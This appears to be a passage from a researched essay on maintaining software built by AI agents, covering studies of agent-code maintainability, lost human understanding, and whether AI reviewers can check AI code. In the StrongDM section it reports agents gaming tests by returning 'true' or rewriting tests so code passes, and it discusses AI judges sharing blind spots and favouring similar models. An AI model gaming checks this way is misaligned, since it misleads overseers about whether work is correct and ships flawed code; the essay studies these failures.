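An experiment by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), helps explain this. The researchers took 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third change in each sequence, an agent did the same task twice, starting once from the code the project's developers had written and once from the code it had produced itself in the earlier steps. The researchers tested five agent programs,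 each with two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, but two steps are too few to tell whether it would keep growing or level off. When the agents also had to keep everything from the earlier steps working, their success rate was 33.6% from the developers' code and 19.6% from their own.

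Most of the harm came from earlier mistakes that had not been fixed. In 68% of cases, the agent's own starting code failed a test from an earlier step, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with everything working. When the starting code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well with their own code as with the developers' code (56.6% against 54.3%, a difference that could be due to chance).

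The agents never saw the tests, and nobody asked them to repair earlier work. In a project with thorough tests, running them would reveal a failure, and the next agent could start by fixing it. The 14-point gap is therefore most relevant to projects with few tests, which probably include many vibe-coded ones.

Passing tests may not completely remove the problem. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from existing projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the versions that passed the project's existing tests, then had an agent do a further task that built on either the agent's version or the human original. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse with agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points.

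The code differed most clearly in how it checked input and handled errors. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the original would have stopped with an error. Later agents left these differences unchanged in 85.9% of the failed tasks that Patel and colleagues examined. But the researchers could link only 20.6% of the failures to these differences, so most of the gap has no clear explanation.

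The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For code that passed its earlier tests, Pan and colleagues' margin of error includes a loss of up to four points on the new task, and Patel and colleagues used older models. Together, the studies suggest that agent-written code has a small disadvantage when it passes its tests and a much larger one when it doesn't. A small disadvantage would also fit Kraishan's finding that agents' merged changes needed no more upkeep than people's over 90 days.

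### Secure code spreads too

Copying can also help a project. In the ETH Zurich study, secure neighbours improved the web applications by 4.4 points on average, slightly more than insecure neighbours harmed them. Asking agents to follow the existing style increased this benefit, although the same instruction spreads flaws in a bad project. If an expert thoroughly checked one page of the clinic's app, the manager could tell later agents to use that page as their model, and they would then copy its access check.

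Agents' earlier work can also make later tasks easier. Pan and colleagues found that, in code that passed its tests, agents tended to use fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) when an earlier change had touched the functions they needed next.

Fixing old flaws may also take little effort, since agents recognised about 70% of their own flaws when asked one short question. If they found and fixed that share in every round, the insecure share in the C and C++ illustration would settle at about 7% instead of 31%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every repair works, and some repairs in Surikov's tests introduced new warnings.

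Tidying code might recover part of its cost by making later AI reviews cheaper. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 changes written by agents, found that AI reviews of lower-quality code used more tokens, and that the size of the changes didn't fully explain this. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that improving the code would reduce review costs.

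Agents rarely do the clean-up on their own, so somebody still has to ask for it. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for agents, such as which command runs the tests, and a line in it can become outdated when the project changes. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) followed three such lines and found that later edits to the files had left all of them in place. Outdated lines could create extra work for agents without changing the share of tasks they completed. Correcting a line takes a single edit, but an agent that works around the problem leaves a record only in its session transcript, which the project's maintainers rarely read.

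## Does anyone still understand the system, and does it matter?

Suppose the clinic's booking app stops sending reminders, and the agent that runs it can't find the cause. Somebody else has to work out how the app is supposed to behave. The clinic's manager has never read the code, and the agent sessions that produced it ended months ago.

In most experiments, people understand code less well when AI writes it for them. The loss is moderate in short tasks and depends a lot on how people use the AI. It is less clear whether this loss leads to worse failures, because the experiments measure what people know about their code, not how long outages last. Two arguments from the 1980s explain why it might.

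### Knowledge in the programmers' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, meaning that someone who has it can do an activity well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the real world and why it is written as it is. They can also see which existing part a requested feature resembles, and so where the change belongs.

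Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text with notes, a lot of written design discussion, and the first group's personal advice. In several major cases, the second group still proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The first group spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

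Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone requests a change that nobody can handle intelligently. He thought it impossible to recover the theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

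By this standard, the clinic's app was never alive, unless an agent can hold a theory. Naur believed only people could. He argued that nobody can write rules for recognising that a new demand resembles an old one, any more than for recognising a face. That was a good reason to exclude the computers of 1985, but language models learn to recognise similarities from examples, without written rules. The other part of his argument still applies to them, because the theory includes knowledge of the world outside the program, which an agent can't get from the code if nobody put it there.

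His evidence is two cases that he had experienced or heard about first-hand. The second was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. Customers' programmers had documentation and training from the producer, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the experienced group solved easily.

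### The hardest cases and the least practice

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a related problem in industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operators with the rest, which usually meant watching the machinery and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw several difficulties with this:

- Operators lose skills that they don't use. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become an inexperienced one, and takes over just when the plant is behaving unusually and needs more skill than normal.
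- They also lose track of the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that preparation.
- People can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour without losing attention. An alarm can watch for them, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.
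- Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because the operators so rarely get to practise.

An on-call engineer whose agent clears the routine alarms is in a similar position. She sees only the problems the agent couldn't solve, including cases like one Lorin Hochstein has described, where an agent's repairs fail and people have to step in. She must also find out what the agent has already changed. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Many engineers who now supervise agents likewise learned the job by writing code themselves.

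Unlike the operators of a chemical plant, a software team can often go back to yesterday's version and investigate calmly. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap, and thought the difficult cases were systems like an aircraft in flight. The clinic can manage without online booking for an afternoon. But switching the app off won't bring back deleted appointments, and some systems, such as a hospital's patient records, can't safely stay off for long.

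### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies Naur's idea to software written with AI. It distinguishes three problems. Technical debt is programmers' long-standing term for the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later, such as copying a booking rule into five pages instead of writing it once. Cognitive debt is missing understanding, which Storey treats as a property of the whole team rather than of one programmer. Intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and agents could consult.

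Storey noticed the difference in a course where student teams built software products. By week eight, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. This is one anecdote, and Storey accepts that the code may have been messy too.

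The distinction is useful because AI can reduce one debt while the others grow. An agent can lower the clinic's technical debt by tidying the code and adding tests, but the manager will know no more about her app. The two hidden debts also make each other worse. When nobody has written down a system's purpose, a new engineer can't understand the system accurately, and so can't record its purpose for the next engineer.

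Neither debt shows up in scanner warnings or failed tests. According to Storey, one reliable sign of cognitive debt is a change that does something the person who made it did not expect. Another is a team's worry about what will happen when a particular colleague leaves.

### Finding faults in one's own and generated code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), a study from Rostock in Germany, is the most direct test of cognitive debt in individuals. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. They were given three small Java tasks, which were to remove a line break from the end of a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate an invoice. Each participant wrote one program by hand and one with the help of an AI chat, and only read the description of the third task.

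The participants didn't know a test of their understanding would follow. The researchers planted four faults in each program a participant had produced, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participant to find them. They also gave the participant a previously unseen, finished program for the third task, which contained five faults.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI chat | Never seen before |
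|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked faults that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants checked their own code in about 20% less time than generated code and found about 11% more faults. Each program had four faults, so they missed roughly one extra fault in every three generated programs. Memory of the original code helped, and participants said they had remembered it for 59.3% of the faults they found in hand-written programs, compared with 34.3% in generated ones.

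The loss was small compared with the time saved. Programming took 14 and a half minutes on average with the chat and nearly 25 minutes without it, and checking the generated code took only 30 seconds longer. However, the participants didn't use the saved time to test the generated code more thoroughly. Some also underestimated the difference in their understanding, as 18 of the 33 who rated it gave both programs the same score.

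The experiment has several limits. Each task needed only a single function, and the gap between hand-written and generated code was only just statistically significant. The AI was a version of Qwen3-32B, a small open model, run on the researchers' own computer with its reasoning mode off. It could answer questions in a chat but couldn't edit files as a coding agent does. Oertel and colleagues think people might learn less with a better model, because they would have fewer mistakes to correct, or might find its code easier to follow.

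The last column of the table may be the most relevant to systems that AI both builds and runs, because an engineer who has to fix what an agent wrote overnight has seen none of the code. Someone who prompts a chat model, reads the answer and pastes it into a project still learns something about the code. Participants found about two-thirds of the faults in unseen code, and about one in eight of the lines they marked as faulty was fine. Programmers have always struggled with unfamiliar code, but the new problem would be that no colleague is familiar with it either.

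### Do people who use agents learn less?

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

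The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. The questions asked, for example, which functions their program contained and what a passage was for. Students mostly had to answer from memory, whereas an engineer at work can open the file. There was no clear gap on the questions that showed a passage and asked how changing it would affect the game, which is close to what an engineer needs to know before a repair.

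All the students then had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a second way to win to their game, with only the chatbot to help. Students who had used the agent did slightly better on average, despite understanding their code less, because they started from a better program. Among students whose first program was equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This comparison is weaker evidence, since a student who reached the same score without an agent was probably the better programmer. Balepur and colleagues measured students' background knowledge with a 12-question quiz, but that can only partly correct for the difference in skill.

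Using an agent also hid differences in skill, because novices produced programs as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well. A clinic that judges a freelancer by whether the app works would therefore learn little about whether they could repair it.

Other experiments test whether AI prevents people from acquiring skills, which is closer to Bainbridge's concern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers, mostly junior engineers according to InfoQ (2026), learn Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant for two coding tasks, a chat with GPT-4o according to Engineer's Codex. On the quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could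 be due to chance.

Bergh (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar trade-off. Students who used ChatGPT scored 89% on coding tasks, against 69% for those who didn't, but recalled less of the work immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). Neither group clearly forgot more than the other over the next 48 hours, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten it faster.

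### Experiments that found no loss

Two small studies summarised by Oertel and colleagues found no overall loss of understanding. Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing project, and GitHub's Copilot improved their performance but not their understanding of the code. Those who repeatedly checked the AI's work understood the code better. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding among 21 people with and without AI, although the participants who let the AI lead did well only while they had it. Studies this small could easily miss a gap as large as the one found in Rostock.

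One larger trial had the opposite result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised their scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

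How people use AI therefore seems to matter more than whether they use it. In Rostock, participants who pasted the task description into the chat and kept most of the generated lines took longest to find faults. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who automatically accepted the agent's edits understood less. Shen and Tamkin found that participants who delegated the work learned less than those who engaged with it. But the participants chose how to work, so part of the pattern may arise because more curious people both ask more questions and learn more.

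This is bad news for AI-built, AI-run systems, because their appeal is that people can delegate almost everything. The experiments may underestimate the loss in such systems, but they may also overestimate how much it matters, because they test individuals on small programs, while a company needs only some of its people to understand any given part. None of the experiments followed experienced engineers for months to see whether their skills declined, as Bainbridge predicted.

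### What companies and developers report

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 engineering leaders who work on complex, critical software at large American and British companies. The leaders, surveyed in July and August 2026, said that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. They also said their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Of the leaders, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging software, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

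These figures support Undo's sales pitch, and they lack a comparison with human-written code, which teams also deploy without everyone fully understanding it. Large companies have incidents regularly, and once AI writes close to half of the code, as JetBrains' survey suggests, many incidents will involve AI-written code by chance. The 35% is also based on managers' estimates of what other people understand. The figures are decent evidence that engineering leaders see a problem, but they can't show how large it is or that poor understanding caused the outages.

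*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When reviewing, 58% understood the intent but not every detail, which may be enough for a new button but not for a new access rule. Eleven percent mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change affected the system's design and blast radius.

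*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviewed 76 articles, reports and other sources, most of them by working programmers. A common complaint was that nobody notices the lack of understanding while the tests pass and new features keep coming, and that it becomes obvious only when someone has to change the code or deal with an incident. One writer described repairs that would take ten minutes for someone who understood the system and four hours for someone who didn't.

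The review collects opinions and experiences, so it can't show how common these problems are, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no counts. The sources also aren't fully independent. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey, who co-wrote the review, popularised the term "cognitive debt" in a blog post. The team did exclude articles that only restated her view.

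### Can an agent understand the system for everyone?

A strong objection is that no single person ever understood a large software system, and companies managed anyway. An agent can now read all the code and explain any part of it on demand, which is more than most colleagues could do.

Storey agrees with the first half and cites 1988 research by Curtis and colleagues that supports it. She thinks a team needs enough shared understanding to make changes safely. In a traditional company, colleagues know whom to call about the payments code, even if that person is on holiday, whereas the clinic has nobody to call.

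The second half of the objection is also partly right. People read unfamiliar code slowly, as the Rostock results show, while an agent can search a large project in minutes. In Naur's compiler example, an agent that searched all the documentation before each change might have found the facilities that the second group overlooked.

But an agent's explanation is least reliable when people most need it. If the clinic's agent can't repair the reminders because it has misunderstood how they work, its explanation will probably contain the same mistake. In Undo's survey, 93% of leaders said that an AI hallucination had at some point led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's root cause. The question didn't measure how often this happens, but the answers show that a convincing explanation can mislead even professional teams.

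A second agent, or the same one in a new session, might catch the error. But Storey warns teams against having AI produce the explanations as well as the code, because fluent documentation makes a team appear to understand the system even if nobody has read it. An explanation is more useful if an engineer uses it to predict what the system will do and then checks the prediction.

### What the code doesn't contain

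Even a perfect reader can't find information that isn't in the code. Suppose the clinic's app contains this line:

```
RETENTION_DAYS = 3650
```

An agent can read a line of code in a clinic's app and correctly explain that it deletes patients' records after ten years, but it can't tell from that line why the period is ten years. The law might require it, the clinic might have promised it to an insurer, or an earlier agent might have picked a round number. If the disk fills up and the agent wants to shorten the period, doing so could be a sensible repair or a breach of law or contract, depending on the reason.

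Promises to outsiders can be even harder to see. A partner practice might download a list of appointments from the app every night. Nothing in the app itself uses the page that provides this list, so an agent tidying the code could reasonably conclude that nobody needs it. The agent might find the nightly downloads in the server's access logs, but only if it thinks to look and the logs go back far enough.

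Rejected alternatives often leave no trace. Perhaps an agent tried a cheaper email service in an earlier session and switched back because the reminders landed in patients' spam folders. The finished code contains only the more expensive service. A later agent told to cut costs would probably switch to the cheaper service again, and the clinic would find out when patients missed their appointments.

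Human programmers cause the same problems when they forget to record their reasons and then change jobs. But a programmer who stays can answer questions about a decision years later, whereas an agent in a new session has only what it or somebody else saved.

### Can written specifications fill the gap?

Written records can supply much of this information. One established form is the architectural decision record, a short note on what a team decided, why, and which options it rejected. A note beside the retention line could say that the insurer's contract requires ten years and that nobody may shorten the period without asking the manager. The team could also write a test that fails if the nightly list disappears. Storey calls such tests executable intent, because they check whether the system serves its purpose as well as whether it runs.

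Writing these notes doesn't always require technical knowledge. The clinic's manager can't explain the code, but she knows about the insurer and the partner practice, so she can reduce the intent debt even though she can't do much about the cognitive debt. She has to record the reasons early, since Storey warns that they are difficult and sometimes impossible to recover later. An agent that tries to reconstruct them may invent plausible ones, so a record is more useful if it also gives its source, such as a contract or a conversation with a named person.

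AI-built systems could have better records than traditional ones. Human programmers usually forget their failed attempts, but an agent's session leaves a transcript of the user's requests and each step the agent took. A saved transcript would show the experiment with the cheaper email service. Somebody would still have to find the few decisions that matter in a very long text, and the reasons an agent gives for its choices aren't always the real ones.

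Specifications contain only what somebody thought to write down, and more than half of the flaws in the 200-app audit involved rules that nobody had stated. Specifications also go out of date, as some lines in agents' instruction files do. An agent that trusts an outdated specification could restore a rule that the clinic abandoned a year ago.

Naur would add that even a complete and current specification isn't enough, because applying it to an unforeseen case takes judgement. His compiler example supports this for people, since the second group had the design in writing and still misapplied it. Researchers could test whether this also holds for current agents by asking them to change projects in ways that conflict with a recorded promise, and counting how often they notice the conflict with and without the record.

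Naur's remedy was to throw the code away and start again, which takes much less work now that agents can rewrite a large program in days. Storey suggests doing this on a small scale, with a team having an agent rebuild one feature with a different design to understand it again. But Naur wanted a new team to learn the problem by solving it. If an agent rewrites the clinic's app by itself, the manager learns nothing about the app, and the partner practice loses its nightly list unless somebody remembers to tell the agent about it.

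## Can AI reliably check the work of AI?

When agents write more code than people can read, a team can have another agent review it. By mid-2026, the best AI reviewers caught about seven in ten known bugs in popular public projects, far more than at the start of the year. They did worse on one large company's private code. Language models also often make the same mistakes, so a second check may miss the same faults as the first and add less than its catch rate suggests.

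### What a second check adds

Suppose the clinic's app has 100 faults, and two reviewers would each miss 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer will miss 20% of the 20 faults left after the first review, so 4 get through. If they tend to miss the same faults, and the second misses 60% of those 20, 12 get through.

```
Unrelated misses:     0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04
Overlapping misses:   0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12
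```

The second reviewer misses 20 of the 100 faults in both cases. When the two reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the second misses 12 of the 20 that the first missed and 8 of the 80 that the first caught. A team therefore can't tell from a reviewer's overall catch rate how many faults it will catch that earlier checks missed. The team would have to test the reviewer on such faults.

### Programs written separately can fail together

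In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method assumes that the versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities.

The students wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Twenty-three versions gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. Eight versions failed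 together on two of the inputs.

The shared faults tended to be subtle misunderstandings of the problem. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student overlooked the same arrangement of the points. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may remove the faults that only one programmer makes and leave the ones that many make. If so, a reviewer similar to the programmer adds least when checking code that has already passed its tests.

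*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a version that passed the 200 tests. For 429 of the million inputs, at least two of these versions failed on the same input, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Several agents made this mistake, in all three languages.

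Voting still reduced failures. A single version failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that voted failed 131 times. But one very bad version caused more than half of all the single-version failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three versions were wrong each time.

### Language models often share mistakes

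*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

Some wrong answers are tempting to people too, so shared training may not fully explain why models make the same mistakes. Whatever the cause, these shared mistakes limit what a vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote couldn't show which one to trust.

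Models also tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had one model mark another's written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. The models in both studies are now old, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

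The pattern also appears in code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. Groups of solutions from different models achieved 44% of the improvement possible if failures were independent, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. No combination beat the best model working alone.

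### How much AI reviewers catch

Finding a fault in finished code is a different task from writing code or answering a question. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this task using 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed in 98 public projects. They asked agents to review the change that had introduced each bug, without telling them it contained one. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged.

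In one benchmark, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs and missed the other half. The researchers chose that split, so it doesn't mean that human reviewers catch half of all bugs. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8% of those that people had missed, so its misses partly overlapped with theirs. Together, people and Opus 5 found 82.1% of the bugs.

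The reviewers had more trouble with some kinds of change:

- **Private code.** Performance fell by up to 25.5% on two very large projects at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. The rest required knowledge of other files, of the business or of how the program behaves when it runs.
- **Bug fixes.** After adjusting for size and other factors, the odds of catching a bug were about half as high when the change was itself a repair. Repairs are most of what an agent on call produces.
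- **Misleading descriptions.** Some agents believed a wrong comment or a wrong summary of the change. An AI writer that misunderstands the problem can therefore pass its misunderstanding on to the reviewer.

The agents also rarely ran the code. Even Opus 5 did so in fewer than one in ten of its steps.

Other tests give lower catch rates, partly because they use older models. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best systems caught about a third of the known defects in 174 changes to Python projects. One of those systems, which used GPT-5-mini, caught 33.7%. The same model caught 33.4% of the bugs that people had missed in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, so the two tests seem about equally hard. Pereira and colleagues also tested Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, which caught only 8.1% of the known defects even though 78% of its comments were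 useful. A team that judges a reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible could therefore easily overestimate how many defects it catches.

False alarms are harder to measure, because a comment that doesn't match the known bug may point to a real one that nobody had recorded. *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026) presents the company Greptile's results for its own reviewer on Martian's independent benchmark. The reviewer had the best balance of any tool in July 2026, but only 76.2% of its comments were correct and it found only 50.6% of the issues.

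Linux kernel developers disagree about whether that kind of trade is worthwhile. Roman Gushchin built Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed kernel changes, and tested it on 1,000 recent bugs. LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system* reports that it found 53% of them, all of which human reviewers had missed. Andrew Morton, a senior maintainer, wants to make its reviews mandatory for memory management code and points to a hit rate of about 60%. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) reports that another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, objects that this rate counts whole reviews. A review with one real bug and four false alarms would count as a hit, and an overworked maintainer would still have to read all five comments.

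People also don't necessarily act on what an AI reviewer finds. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues but didn't increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time. The 82.1% is the share of bugs that appear anywhere in the combined findings, so a team would probably fix fewer.

### Does another company's model help?

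Most of the code in these review benchmarks probably came from people, so the results don't show whether a model misses the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. When the ETH Zurich researchers asked agents to look for bugs, the agents recognised about 70% of the security flaws they had copied, which suggests that self-review is useful.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared self-review with review by a rival company's model. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewing model then read each program and submitted a final version, without being able to run any code. The table shows the share of problems solved.

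| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5's programs solved only six more of the 116 problems when Claude reviewed them than when GPT-5.5 reviewed them itself. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13 that had worked. The reviewer's skill seems to matter more than whether a different company made it. Claude working alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, so a team with access to both would have done best to let Claude write the code. A reviewer that only comments, or that has to run the tests before it changes anything, would probably break fewer working programs.

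In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh Claude session found 56 of the errors. A second Claude review raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while a review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85 (56.7%). GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors and 69% of those Claude had missed, so the two models tended to miss the same errors, though the overlap was far from complete.

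Much of that 14-point gain may again come from a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as one review from each model, and the gap of about four points could be due to chance. On the ten programs, Claude's reviews of its own work scored slightly better than GPT-5.4's because they contained fewer false alarms. Song's software also matched comments to errors automatically, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

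A model from another company is therefore worth using if it is about as good as the first one, but the added benefit of switching companies looks small, around four or five percentage points in these two studies. A weaker model can make the code worse.

### StrongDM's factory without human reviewers

StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, has a three-person team whose members must not write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, describes how the team has worked since July 2025. Its members write specifications and scenarios, and agents work until the software performs well enough. As a rough guide, McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer.

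The agents soon found shortcuts, passing narrow tests by writing `return true`, which makes a function return "yes" for every input. If a test checks only that a manager is allowed to open the payroll system, this code passes but also lets everyone else in. When tests are stored with the code, an agent can also rewrite them so that the code passes whatever it does.

The team replaced most of this testing with three things:

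- **Hidden scenarios.** These describe what a user does from start to finish. The team often keeps them outside the project, so the coding agents can't write code to fit them.
- **Replicas of outside services.** The team built working copies of Okta (a login service), Jira, Slack and three Google products. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.
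- **A satisfaction score.** A language model estimates what share of all the runs through the scenarios would have satisfied the user.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works, so the agent checking the code may miss the same thing as the agent that wrote it. This objection applies most clearly to the satisfaction score, given the bias that Goel and colleagues found in AI judges. It could also apply to the replicas. If an agent misunderstands what Okta does when a login expires, it may build that mistake into both the product and the copy of Okta, and every scenario would pass. The team could check for this by sending the same requests to the real service and comparing the replies.

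The objection is weaker for the scenarios. If people choose them, the scenarios bring in knowledge that the coding agents lack. Running the software thousands of times is also a stronger check than reading its code, as the AI reviewers in Yang and colleagues' benchmark mostly did. Hiding the scenarios is a sensible defence against cheats like `return true`, because an agent can't easily game a test it hasn't seen.

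But an average satisfaction score is a poor measure of security, because ordinary customers don't notice flaws like the invoice one. Scenarios in which a stranger tries to get in would reveal it, but only if the team treated even one successful attempt as a failure of the whole product. Those scenarios matter more than typical ones for software that controls access to a company's systems.

McCarthy gives no counts of faults or outages, so the account shows that a team can work this way but not how safe the product is. Willison (2026), a programmer from outside the company, saw a demonstration, which is evidence that the system existed but can't establish whether it was secure. StrongDM's customers would also have difficulty judging its security. As Stanford Law School points out, no industry standard defines what satisfaction score is high enough, and it is unclear who would be liable for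 a fault in code that no person had seen.

### Checks that don't share a model's blind spots

Some checks don't use a language model. A compiler applies fixed rules, a proof checker applies the rules of logic, and a booking service can be tested by whether users get their bookings. These checks can reject code even when the model that wrote it assigns it high confidence.

A strict compiler can catch some faults but not others, as two examples from Knight and Leveson's experiment show. One student's function returned no value in certain cases, so the program used whatever happened to be in memory. The compilers of the time accepted this, but Rust's would reject it. In another version, the programmer typed `y[i]` where the calculation needed `y[j]`. Both are valid numbers, so Rust's compiler would accept the mistake.

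A machine-checked proof can cover much more, because it can show that a stated rule holds for every possible input. For the online shop, the rule could be:

```
For every request r and invoice i:
if the reply to r contains i, then i belongs to the customer who sent r
```

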